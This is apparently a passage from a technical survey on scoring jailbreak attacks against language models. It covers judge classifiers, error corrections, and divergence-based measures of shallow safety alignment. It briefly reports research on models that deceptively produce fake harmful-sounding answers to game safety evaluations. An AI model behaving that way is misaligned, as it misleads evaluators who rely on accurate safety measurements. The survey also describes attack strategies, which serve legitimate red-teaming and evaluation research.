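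A classifier can also label harm and refusal separately. Qwen3Guard, the judge in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), does this, so a tester can tell a harmless answer from a refusal.

Some attacks use a judge during their search to check whether they have succeeded. If the same judge then produces the final score, the attack may be exploiting that judge's mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier for use during attacks. On the human-labelled set, the final classifier made 41 errors and the second made 51, with 26 in common. They considered this overlap small enough, but the final classifier also made about half of the second one's errors.

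### General models with written instructions

A general chat model used as a judge can apply whatever definition the tester writes. *Beyond Creed* (2026) instructs the judge to assess whether a response materially helps with the harmful goal and to ignore disclaimers. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) requires a feasible, coherent and substantive answer, so an evasive response fails even if it contains no refusal phrase.

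Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B as JailbreakBench's judge because it agreed with the experts about as often as GPT-4 did and its weights are public. Anyone can run the same judge later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a commercial model.

Safety training can make models refuse to judge harmful responses. Llama 3 70B often refused until its instructions were rewritten, and the 8-billion-parameter version still refused often afterwards. Judges can also record a success when a response merely rephrases the prohibited question. Chu and colleagues found in *JailbreakRadar* that even advanced models often made this mistake.

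A judge can have high overall agreement with a better judge and still miss most successful jailbreaks. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested general models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges, and they agreed with a frontier judge on nearly four fifths of responses. These judges classified compliant answers as evasions and reported less than a twentieth of the actual jailbreak success. Since most of the responses were refusals, a judge could miss almost every success and still agree with the frontier judge most of the time. A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model it is judging. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), agreement with people was lowest for a weak model that often wrote incoherent replies.

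### StrongREJECT and empty jailbreaks

The judge that Souly and colleagues built for StrongREJECT measures usefulness. A general model reads the original request and the response, writes out its reasoning, and decides whether the response is a refusal. It also rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling these ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

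where refused is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If the vague "yes" above got a 2 for specific and a 1 for convincing, these would become 0.25 and 0, and its score would be 0.125. String matching would count the same response as a full success.

Five paid annotators rated responses to 60 of the StrongREJECT prompts under 17 attacks. The responses came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Dolphin, a version of Mixtral whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin gave harmful answers, which the other three rarely did. Souly's team compared the median human rating for each of 1,361 responses with the scores from nine automated judges, six of which appear here.

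| Judge | Average error | Average absolute error | Correlation with human ranking of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned small model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, general model with rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.85 |

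A positive average error means the judge overstated how harmful the responses were. The published errors imply that people gave about three quarters of the responses a zero, and that string matching counted roughly 65% of those as successes. That false positive rate is almost the same as in Chao's test.

The OpenAI filter's overall error looks moderate because it correctly gave low scores to most of the harmless responses. On responses that people rated above zero, its average absolute error was 0.761, compared with 0.196 for the StrongREJECT rubric and 0.239 for HarmBench. The last column covers only GPT-3.5 Turbo and 17 attacks, so the differences among 0.82, 0.85 and 0.90 could easily be due to chance. In this test, StrongREJECT did slightly better than the HarmBench classifier, and both did far better than string matching.

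Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published 43% attack success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translates requests into Scots Gaelic. The full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Many were what they call empty jailbreaks, in which the model doesn't refuse but doesn't provide anything useful either.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested the hypothesis that attacks which overcome refusal also make a model less competent. The first experiment applied 37 attacks to all 313 StrongREJECT prompts and sent the results to Dolphin. Dolphin already answered such prompts without an attack, so any difference in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. The second experiment applied the attacks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and sent those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that produced the fewest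 refusals from safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers.

The evidence for a trade-off has a weakness, because the team used string matching to measure refusals. By this measure, an attack that turned every response into gibberish would appear to overcome refusal completely, even though it ruined the answers and gave the attacker nothing useful. Some of the correlation may come from cases like this.

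Some attacks do preserve competence. The best single attack scored between 0.72 and 0.74 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Choosing the best of the 37 attacks for each prompt raised the scores to between 0.95 and 0.99, so these models were vulnerable to someone who tried many attacks.

A usefulness score depends on both a model's safety training and its ability, as Souly and colleagues intended. This makes it suitable for estimating how much help a malicious user could get from a model today. It is less suitable for comparing the safety training of a weak model and a strong one, because the weak model may score lower just for writing worse answers. HarmBench's standard, which also counts failed attempts, is better for that comparison.

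### Scoring a request in parts

A single overall judgment can miss gaps in a long response. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, borrow a method from exam marking. A language model breaks the harmful request into at most five sub-questions and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It then removes irrelevant sentences from the response, matches the remaining ones to the sub-questions and scores each sub-answer as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The final score is the weighted sum

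S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

One response to a request for bomb-making instructions listed baking ingredients, gave vague assembly steps and left out detonation. JADES assigned the three parts weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 and scores of 0, 0.25 and 0. The total was 0.1125, which counts as a failed jailbreak because it isn't above 0.25.

Three people labelled each of 400 responses as failed, partially successful or successful. When partial successes counted as successes, JADES agreed with the majority label 98.5% of the time. With all three categories, agreement fell to 86.3%, mostly because JADES classified 48 of the 117 full successes as partial ones.

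The JADES paper reports that every other judge it tested was less than 89% accurate. Its error figures imply an accuracy of about 87% for both string matching and StrongREJECT's fine-tuned classifier. String matching agreed with the experts on only 56% of the responses in Chao's test, so its accuracy clearly depends on the sample. In the JADES sample, people labelled 64% of the responses as at least partial successes, which favours judges that rarely record a failure. The labellers also gave credit for the kind of completeness that JADES measures, so some of its lead over judges that define success differently may come from that match.

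Breaking a request into parts can introduce errors. Two people who checked 100 sets of sub-questions accepted 98. In one rejected set, the request was to explain a false claim about the 2020 US election, but a sub-question was whether the response corrected the claim, so a truthful correction would have counted as help with disinformation. The results also depend on the underlying model. Those with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini agreed 97% of the time in the two-category test, while those with GPT-4.1 agreed with GPT-4o's only 61% of the time, because GPT-4.1 often refused the task.

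JADES can also check facts, which StrongREJECT doesn't require when it rates how specific and convincing an answer is. An optional step splits the response into individual claims and looks them up on Wikipedia. On 200 responses to questions with known answers, this step raised accuracy across the three categories from 85% to 97%. Those questions had short, verifiable answers, so the improvement may be smaller for open-ended requests.

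### Binary labels and graded scores

A binary label makes an ASR easy to calculate and explain, but it gives the same result for a vague hint and a complete set of instructions if both count as successful attacks. A graded score keeps that difference, but the tester has to choose a threshold to turn it into an ASR, and this choice can affect the ASR more than the judge's errors do.

JADES re-scored an attack on Llama 2 7B that had an ASR of 94% under JailbreakBench's judge. The ASR was 66% with a threshold just above 0.25, which includes partial successes, and 14% with a threshold of 0.75. The 14% is probably too low, since JADES had missed 41% of the full successes in the human-labelled sample. If it missed the same share here, the true figure would be about 23%, still far below 66%. Both thresholds come from earlier work on rating scales, not from evidence about how much partial help increases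 real harm.

The choice of threshold can also reverse which model looks safer. Suppose that one model gives 10 complete answers in 100, each with a score of 1, while another gives 40 slightly useful answers, each with a score of 0.25, and both refuse the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, the ASRs are 10% and 0%. With a threshold of 0.2, they are 10% and 40%. Averaging the scores avoids the threshold and gives 0.10 for both models, but it gives four slightly useful answers the same weight as one complete answer. If the request is about a dangerous weapon, the complete answer is probably much more harmful. Publishing the number of responses at each score would let readers apply their own threshold or weights.

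Errors near the threshold affect an ASR most, so human checks should include many responses with scores close to it. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) did this for a graded judge with a threshold of 0.5. A person labelled 250 responses, chosen by oversampling scores just above and below the threshold, and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. Using the human labels would have changed the estimated ASRs by at most 7.2 percentage points and would not have changed the main ordering.

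More categories also give judges more ways to disagree. In *Beyond Creed*, two language models labelled responses as refusals, compliant answers or borderline cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 with three categories and 0.71 with two. The third category is worth this small loss of agreement because it shows how many of the "successes" were borderline.

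A single scale still can't distinguish every kind of failure, since StrongREJECT gives both refusals and incoherent text a score of zero. The human annotators in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* instead sorted responses into refusals, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent text. Readers can use those four counts to calculate a non-refusal rate, a compliance rate or a harmful-compliance rate, and to see how much of a model's low ASR comes from incoherence.

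## Judge errors that differ from one model to another

A judge can make many mistakes and still rank two models correctly if it makes them equally often on both. The comparison is distorted when the judge misclassifies one model's responses more often than the other's, or in a different direction. Tests such as JailbreakBench's usually pool responses from several models and report one true positive rate and one false positive rate per judge, which can hide large differences in the judge's error rates from one model to another.

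### How judge errors change an ASR

Chouldechova and colleagues work out the effect for a one-shot ASR. Let α be the true success probability, TPR the judge's true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. A share α of the responses is truly harmful, and the judge labels a fraction TPR of those harmful. The rest are harmless, but the judge still labels a fraction FPR of them harmful. On average, the tester will therefore measure

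expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two models each have an α of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures determine the judge's error rates, shown here with 1,000 responses per model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Harmful responses labelled harmful | 380 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
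| Harmless responses labelled harmful | 80 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |
| ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each model's responses. For model A, most are missed harmful responses, which lower the ASR. For model B, most are false positives, which raise it. These errors create a false gap of 14 percentage points between the models, and adding prompts would only make that gap look more certain.

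If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the formula gives

difference in expected ASR = (TPR − FPR) × (α_A − α_B).

If a judge has the same error rates on both models and does better than guessing, its TPR is higher than its FPR, so the measured difference between the models is smaller than the true one but in the same direction. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, a true gap of ten points is measured as eight. Equal error rates can make a small difference hard to detect, but only unequal rates or chance can create a gap between equally safe models or reverse a real one.

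Researchers have found judge errors that differ between models in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team that found its rule-based and GPT-4 judges both often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding that judges had a higher false positive rate on models trained with circuit breakers than on ordinary models. Circuit breakers are a defence that makes a model write garbled text when it encounters unsafe content.

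False positives matter most for safe models, because nearly all of a safe model's responses are harmless. Suppose the true rate α is 0.01 and the TPR is 0.90. With an FPR of 0.10, about the best in JailbreakBench's test of judges, the expected ASR is 10.8%, more than ten times the true rate. With an FPR of 0.05, it is 5.9%. Two equally safe models could have measured ASRs this far apart because of their writing styles. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation, where a false positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured rate of a violation that occurs in 0.1% of items.

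### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for α gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For model A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, and for model B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. Both equal 0.5, the true value. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the two rates from a small set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

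The correction adds random error. Suppose a tester scores model B on 400 prompts and estimates the judge's error rates from 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses. The corrected score is still 0.50, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.65, roughly three times as wide as the interval around the uncorrected score. The interval widens as the TPR gets closer to the FPR, and the formula is undefined if they are equal. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the TPR to be the larger of the two. The corrected score can also fall below 0 or above 1 by chance. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the boundaries they are given, limits the corrected rate to between 0 and 1 and reports it only as a check on the main, uncorrected result.

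The tester also has to measure the judge's error rates on the model being scored. If the tester averaged the judge's rates over models A and B, the TPR would be 0.83 and the FPR 0.23, and the "corrected" scores would be 0.38 and 0.62. The false gap would grow from 14 points to 23.

Some researchers use a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. The judge flagged 600 of model B's responses and was right about 450, so its precision is 0.75 and the corrected ASR is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. This is too low because it leaves out the 50 harmful responses that the judge missed. For model A the same correction gives 0.38, so the two models still look different. The complete sum is

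α = ASR × precision + (1 − ASR) × share of unflagged responses that are harmful.

For model B, the second term is 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.05, which brings the total back to 0.50. This version is also convenient because people can label a random sample of the flagged responses and another of the unflagged ones. A single random sample of 100 responses from a model with a true rate of 5% would contain only about five harmful responses, far too few to estimate a TPR.

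The precision correction works well when a judge flags many harmless responses but misses few harmful ones. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* uses this correction, and its human audit found that its judge labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant responses as refusals. Gao (2026) also recommends the correction in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, but warns that it can't correct for a judge that misses many harmful responses. Gao ran four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set, about 45% of which people had labelled harmful, and the results show how serious this problem can be. The last two columns are calculated from the precision and true positive rates Gao reports.

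| Judge | Precision | True positive rate | Measured ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

The correction brings the HarmBench classifier close to the human figure but moves Phi-3.5-mini further from it. The full formula would be exact for Qwen2.5-3B if its error rates were known exactly, but it would be useless in practice because a one-point error in the measured ASR would become an error of about 19 points in the corrected ASR.

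The three general models are small, and Gao used one prompt without tuning it, so the low true positive rates are partly due to the prompt. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage because its developers had used essentially the same human labels to track its training. The comparison provides little evidence of how well a frontier model would judge.

### Two judges on the same responses

Beyer and colleagues looked for model-specific differences on a much larger scale. They ran ten attacks against 25 models, using the 300 HarmBench prompts that don't concern copyright, and collected 5,269,564 responses. The HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's fine-tuned small model each labelled every response, with scores above 0.5 counted as successes. Some runs failed for technical reasons, but this matters little for comparing the judges, since both labelled the same responses.

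StrongREJECT consistently gave lower ASRs, as expected from its stricter definition of success. The gap between the judges varied, with differences of up to 24 percentage points across models and up to 25 for particular attacks. This variation can distort comparisons between models, which a constant gap would not do. The gap varied considerably even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate. The HarmBench classifier counts attempts and StrongREJECT measures usefulness, so they can both be right when they disagree about a poor answer. Beyer and colleagues reason that wherever the two disagree, at least one must also disagree with people, but this assumes a single definition of success. A weak model that complies but writes poorly would show a wide gap just because the definitions differ. The 24-point gap therefore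 measures how much the choice of judge can matter, and an unknown part of it is judge error.

People checked the comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT, the earlier example of a significant difference. The table gives the share of responses judged safe. Beyer and colleagues calculated the p-values for 313 prompts per model.

| Who judged | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
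|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | about 0.004 |
| People | 92% | 90% | about 0.38 |

The automated judge rated both models less safe than people did, by 4.5 points for o1 and 11.1 for Claude. This widened the difference between the models from two points to 8.6. Equal error rates on both models can't explain this, because they would be expected to shrink the difference. The automated figures are estimates from a chart and the human ones are rounded, but these inaccuracies are probably too small to account for the discrepancy.

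The human check removes the strong evidence that o1 was safer than Claude on this test. It doesn't establish that the models were equally safe, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from Claude being about 2.5 points safer to o1 being about 6.5 points safer. A tester with only the automated verdicts would have had no sign of a problem.

### An audit of flagged responses

The largest set of human labels comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., ICML 2026), by a team that overlaps with Beyer's. They used 100 HarmBench prompts and four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 27B. The five attack methods ranged from sending the plain prompt repeatedly to sending up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of it.

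People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and those rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. The raters assessed whether the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. The team rated 2,370 responses and hired labellers rated the rest after passing a short quiz. The team checked 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed with them 95% of the time on whether a response was harmful.

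The team then tested the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful for every combination of model and attack. Many results were close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. On responses to plain prompts, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for the larger Gemma. Moving the threshold between harmless and harmful didn't help much. For JailJudge on Llama's responses, the probability that a harmful response scored higher than a harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

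These figures are far below the 78% to 93% accuracy that the HarmBench classifier reached in other tests. The main reason is probably that Schwinn and colleagues, to save labour, asked people to rate only responses that StrongREJECT's classifier had already flagged as harmful. This left out nearly all the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. Suppose a model gives 800 obvious refusals and 200 responses that are flagged. A second judge that is right about all the refusals but only half of the flagged responses would be 90% accurate on the full set and 50% accurate on the set that people rated.

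The paper's claim that judges perform near chance in adversarial evaluations is too broad, because its evidence covers only responses that one judge had already flagged, in a sample balanced between harmful and harmless. Llama Guard 3 may also disagree with the raters partly because it applies a content policy, while they looked for attempts to comply. The finding is still serious, because an ASR counts flagged responses as successes. But the audit can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, so it supports a correction for precision but not the full correction.

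The March 2026 preprint also contradicts itself about how many flagged responses were harmful. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, although 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The percentages are probably swapped, because the preprint also states that the number of responses falls with each higher rating from 1 to 5, so the three harmful ratings could cover at most 60% of them. If 22% is right, more than three quarters of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were false. That isn't a general error rate for StrongREJECT, because some attacks contributed far more responses than others.

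The judges' accuracy also depended on the prompt and the type of harm. A model that fails mostly in areas where judges miss many failures will look safer than one that fails elsewhere. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of recent frontier models, reports its evaluator's error rates separately for each type of harm and each model, which helps readers spot such differences.

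### Why agreement between judges is not enough

Using several judges and trusting the verdicts on which they agree can reduce errors, but only if the judges don't all make the same ones. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and their agreement is no reason for extra confidence.

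Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with a concordance score,

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and p is the share of judges that label a response harmful. The score is 1 when all four judges agree, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. High average concordance on a prompt did not reliably go with high accuracy. On several prompts, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels.

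To test whether the judges shared errors, the team set one aside and selected the responses that all the others had got wrong. If errors were independent, the remaining judge should have done about as well on these responses as on the rest. Its accuracy fell sharply, in one case to 17%. The judges may rely on the same superficial signs, such as alarming vocabulary or the absence of an apology. Much of their training material is similar, which would make this likely. To help developers improve their judges, the team compiled JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 responses that at most one judge classified correctly.

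They also propose ReliableBench, a subset consisting of the 41 prompts on which the judges were most accurate. Restricting the test to these prompts raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%, although the starting point is 53% in a figure caption. The improvement may be somewhat smaller on new responses, because the team used the same labels to choose the prompts and to measure the improvement. Even 70% is low for a judge that decides between two categories, though again this figure is for flagged responses.

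ReliableBench also reduces coverage. With 41 prompts instead of 100, a 95% interval around an ASR near one half widens from about ±10 points to ±15. The remaining prompts are those whose harm is easy to recognise. If subtle propaganda is hard to judge and explicit violence is easy, as Schwinn and colleagues suggest, the subset mainly measures robustness against explicit violence, and a model could improve its score without becoming any safer on propaganda. The judge tracks the success criteria better on this subset, but the prompts represent a different distribution.

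### Writing style

Style alone can change a judge's error rates. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from JailbreakBench's data and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as storytelling. People relabelled the rewritten responses, and their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had barely changed how harmful the responses were.

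Bullet points made little difference, but storytelling had a large effect on some judges. The last two columns show the ASR each judge would report for a model whose true ASR is 50%, calculated from the error rates.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed: original → story | False positives: original → story | ASR, original | ASR, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 55% | 39% |
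| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 30% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 55% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 54% | 58% |

The HarmBench classifier would make a model that tells stories look 16 points safer than an equally harmful model that writes plainly, while Llama Guard 3 would make it look slightly less safe. Each error rate comes from only 50 responses, so one response changes a rate by two points, and the smaller differences could easily be chance. The rise from 12% to 36% is 12 more missed responses, which is harder to attribute to chance.

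Real models differ in style less neatly than these rewritten texts do, and no model writes everything as a story. But an attack that wraps a request in fiction will often get fiction back. A judge that misses harmful content in stories would then underestimate both how well the attack works and how vulnerable some models are to it. Style can also matter when the judge is a general language model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that such judges favour their own writing, which is a reason not to use a model as the judge in a comparison that includes it.

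### Harmful-sounding answers that are wrong

A response can also mislead a judge through its content. If a user asks how to make a poison and the model confidently describes a harmless mixture, the answer has the tone and structure of a successful jailbreak. A human or automated judge that doesn't know the mixture is harmless will probably label the answer harmful.

According to Schwinn and colleagues' summary, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes models that deceptively write something that sounds harmful instead of refusing. Safety classifiers count these responses as successful attacks. Such a model would have a higher attack success rate (ASR) than one that refuses openly, even if neither gives the user any real help.

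Models can also give wrong answers out of ordinary confusion. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that hallucinated answers, in which a model makes things up, trigger false positives in commonly used judges. Chouldechova and colleagues, who cite this finding, suspect that attacks built from strings of nonsense cause more hallucinations than other attacks and so get credit for more false successes. In an extreme case, the judge that Huang's team used for their decoding-settings attack flagged responses that contained only special tokens and no words, and the team had to filter these out.

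Whether a judge is wrong to count a factually incorrect answer as a success depends on the definition of success. HarmBench counts failed attempts, so a muddled but genuine attempt at a weapon recipe is a correct positive. A deliberately false recipe is harder to classify, because the model only appears to comply. If success requires a useful answer, both recipes should score near zero, but a judge that rates how specific and convincing an answer is may give them high marks. Looking up the individual claims, as JADES can, would catch some of these errors. For specialised subjects, a tester may need an expert to read the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* told its raters to ignore whether the instructions worked, so comparing a judge with its human labels would not reveal these errors.

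### False positives over many responses

False positives accumulate in any-of-K tests, as described earlier. If a judge wrongly flags each response independently with probability f, a perfectly safe model has an expected ASR of 1 − (1 − f)^K, which is 63% when f is 1% and K is 100. This accumulation also magnifies differences in the judge's false positive rate between models. If the rate is 0.5% for one perfectly safe model and 2% for another, their one-shot ASRs would differ by 1.5 points, too little to notice in most tests, but their any-of-100 ASRs would be 39% and 87%.

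To keep the chance of a false success below 5% per prompt, a judge would need a false positive rate under 0.05% with 100 responses, and under about 0.0005% with 10,000. None of the judges described here comes close to either rate. False successes usually accumulate more slowly than the formula predicts, because a judge's errors are not fully independent: it tends to repeat its mistakes on similar responses to the same prompt. If all the false positives fell on 1% of the prompts, the ASR would stay at 1% however many responses the tester collected.

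Schwinn and colleagues still found large effects. On the smallest Gemma model, the attack that sends thousands of altered copies of a prompt had the highest ASR of the five attacks before correction, and the lowest after they multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision for that attack. This correction may go too far when a prompt has several flagged responses, because only one of them needs to be harmful for the attack to succeed. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right rises to 71% with five flags and 92% with ten. The team therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first.

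Beyer and colleagues recommend that people screen the responses a judge flags as harmful, especially in any-of-K tests. The work is manageable because a reader can move on to the next prompt after confirming one harmful response. With 100 prompts and a reasonably precise judge, that could mean reading a few hundred responses out of many thousands. They also suggest checking about 100 responses by hand whenever a judge meets a new attack or defence, and they note that human readers make false positives too. Screening the flagged responses removes most of the false successes, but it doesn't find successes on prompts where the judge missed every harmful response. A tester who wants an unbiased ASR therefore also has to read some of the responses that the judge passed as safe.

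## Models released without a base checkpoint

Divergence from the base checkpoint measures alignment depth without a judge. It is meant to show what safety training changed, so it requires knowing how the model behaved before that training. If we have only the released model, and it gives a harmful continuation a probability of 1%, we can't tell whether safety training lowered that from 90% or the model was never likely to write it.

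*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) defines a model as shallowly aligned if it behaves safely over the first few response tokens but its probabilities for later tokens stay close to the base model's. According to the paper, training might produce this pattern because later tokens follow so predictably from earlier ones that a training update changes their probabilities very little, so most of the change happens near the start.

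### Divergence at each token

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. The tester gives both models the same request and the first k − 1 tokens of the same harmful response, then compares their probabilities for token k. If P(v) is the aligned model's probability for token v and Q(v) is the base model's, the divergence at that position is

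Dₖ = Σ P(v) × ln[ P(v) / Q(v) ],

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Averaging Dₖ over many responses gives a curve of divergence against position.

Suppose that the vocabulary had only two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that continues the harmful answer.

| Position | Aligned model: refuse / continue | Base model: refuse / continue | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 2.16 |
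| Second token, after a harmful first token | 0.15 / 0.85 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.01 |

For the first token, the sum is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.90), or 2.24 − 0.08 = 2.16. The aligned model is very likely to refuse here, while the base model is likely to answer. Once a harmful response has begun, both models will probably continue it, so the divergence almost disappears.

The formula isn't symmetric, so swapping the two models changes the first value from 2.16 to 3.20. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) averages the two directions, which would give 2.68 here. Papers therefore need to state which version they use so that readers can compare their numbers.

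### An early peak in Llama 2 and Gemma

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (ICLR 2025) used this measure on two pairs of models, Llama 2 7B with its chat version and Gemma 7B with its instruction-tuned version. Qi and colleagues calculated the divergence at each token of harmful answers to 330 requests, which a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

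In a second experiment, the team made the base models begin their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. This suggests that pretraining had already taught these models how a text that begins with a refusal usually continues. Safety training could therefore make them look safe by doing little more than making such openings likely.

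However, an early peak in divergence isn't specific to safety. Qi and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2024), who found that differences between aligned and base models also fade over longer responses in other contexts. A tester can check for this by also measuring divergence on harmless prompts. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety, found high, sustained divergence on safety prompts but very low divergence on general prompts. That contrast is better evidence of deep safety training than the safety-prompt curve alone.

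The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence for shallow alignment is compatible, in selected models and settings, with the hypothesis that training after the base stage changes only style, but doesn't establish it. The selection is narrow partly because a divergence study can include only models whose base checkpoints are available.

### Which models are missing

According to Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, OpenAI's open-weight release consisted of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) lists no base checkpoint for either model or for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

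Qwen, Alibaba's model team, released base models for most sizes of Qwen3, but not for Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest models of their two types in the release. The omission is easy to miss because the release note describes the trained models as available "along with their pre-trained counterparts". A Hugging Face user discussion, *Two of the base models are missing*, identified the exceptions, and by early 2026 users there had opened six threads asking for the 32B base. The later Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B also lacked a released base model. Its documentation reported results for one, but users, including ricardo-rei in *No base model*, couldn't find it and asked for its release.

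Missing base checkpoints limit which models a study can compare. Li and colleagues measured HarmBench ASRs of 26.2% for Qwen3-8B, 22.5% for Qwen3-14B, 19.0% for Qwen3-32B and 3.3% for gpt-oss-20b. The last two have no public base, so a divergence study would have had to leave out the two models with the lowest ASRs. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, and gpt-oss-20b also refused many harmless requests. But if developers withhold the bases of their larger or more heavily trained models, findings from other models may not apply to those. Qi's team chose Llama 2 and Gemma because it thought their safety training was closest to that of leading commercial models, but that judgment is now out of date.

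The word "base" can also refer to a model that has already had safety training. Li and colleagues use it for any model before their own additional training, including gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had already trained to refuse. Zhang and colleagues seem to use "Base Model" for a released model without an added defence. Divergence from such a model measures only the effect of the latest training, not everything the developer did.

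### Bases with different starting points

Even when every model in a comparison has a public base, the bases may differ in how safe they are before safety training. Qi's two base models gave harmful responses to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests when their responses weren't prefilled with the start of a refusal. Some of that gap may reflect how well each base follows instructions, but it shows that safety training had more harmful behaviour to change in one model than in the other.

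A developer can also make the base safer by removing harmful material from the pretraining data. If the base in the two-token example refused with probability 0.60 instead of 0.10, the divergence at the first token would be 0.42 instead of 2.16, even though the aligned model was the same. The safety training would appear to have done much less, and a reader who treated divergence as a safety score would penalise the developer for starting with a safer model.

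It can be hard to find out how a base model was trained. On the page for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a user asked Qwen whether the model had received any instruction or safety training. The card called it a "pre-trained only model" but, according to the user, also listed its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The mention of post-training may be a mistake, since the card for the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base lists only pretraining. Without an answer from Qwen, a researcher can't be sure what a comparison with the 9B base would measure.

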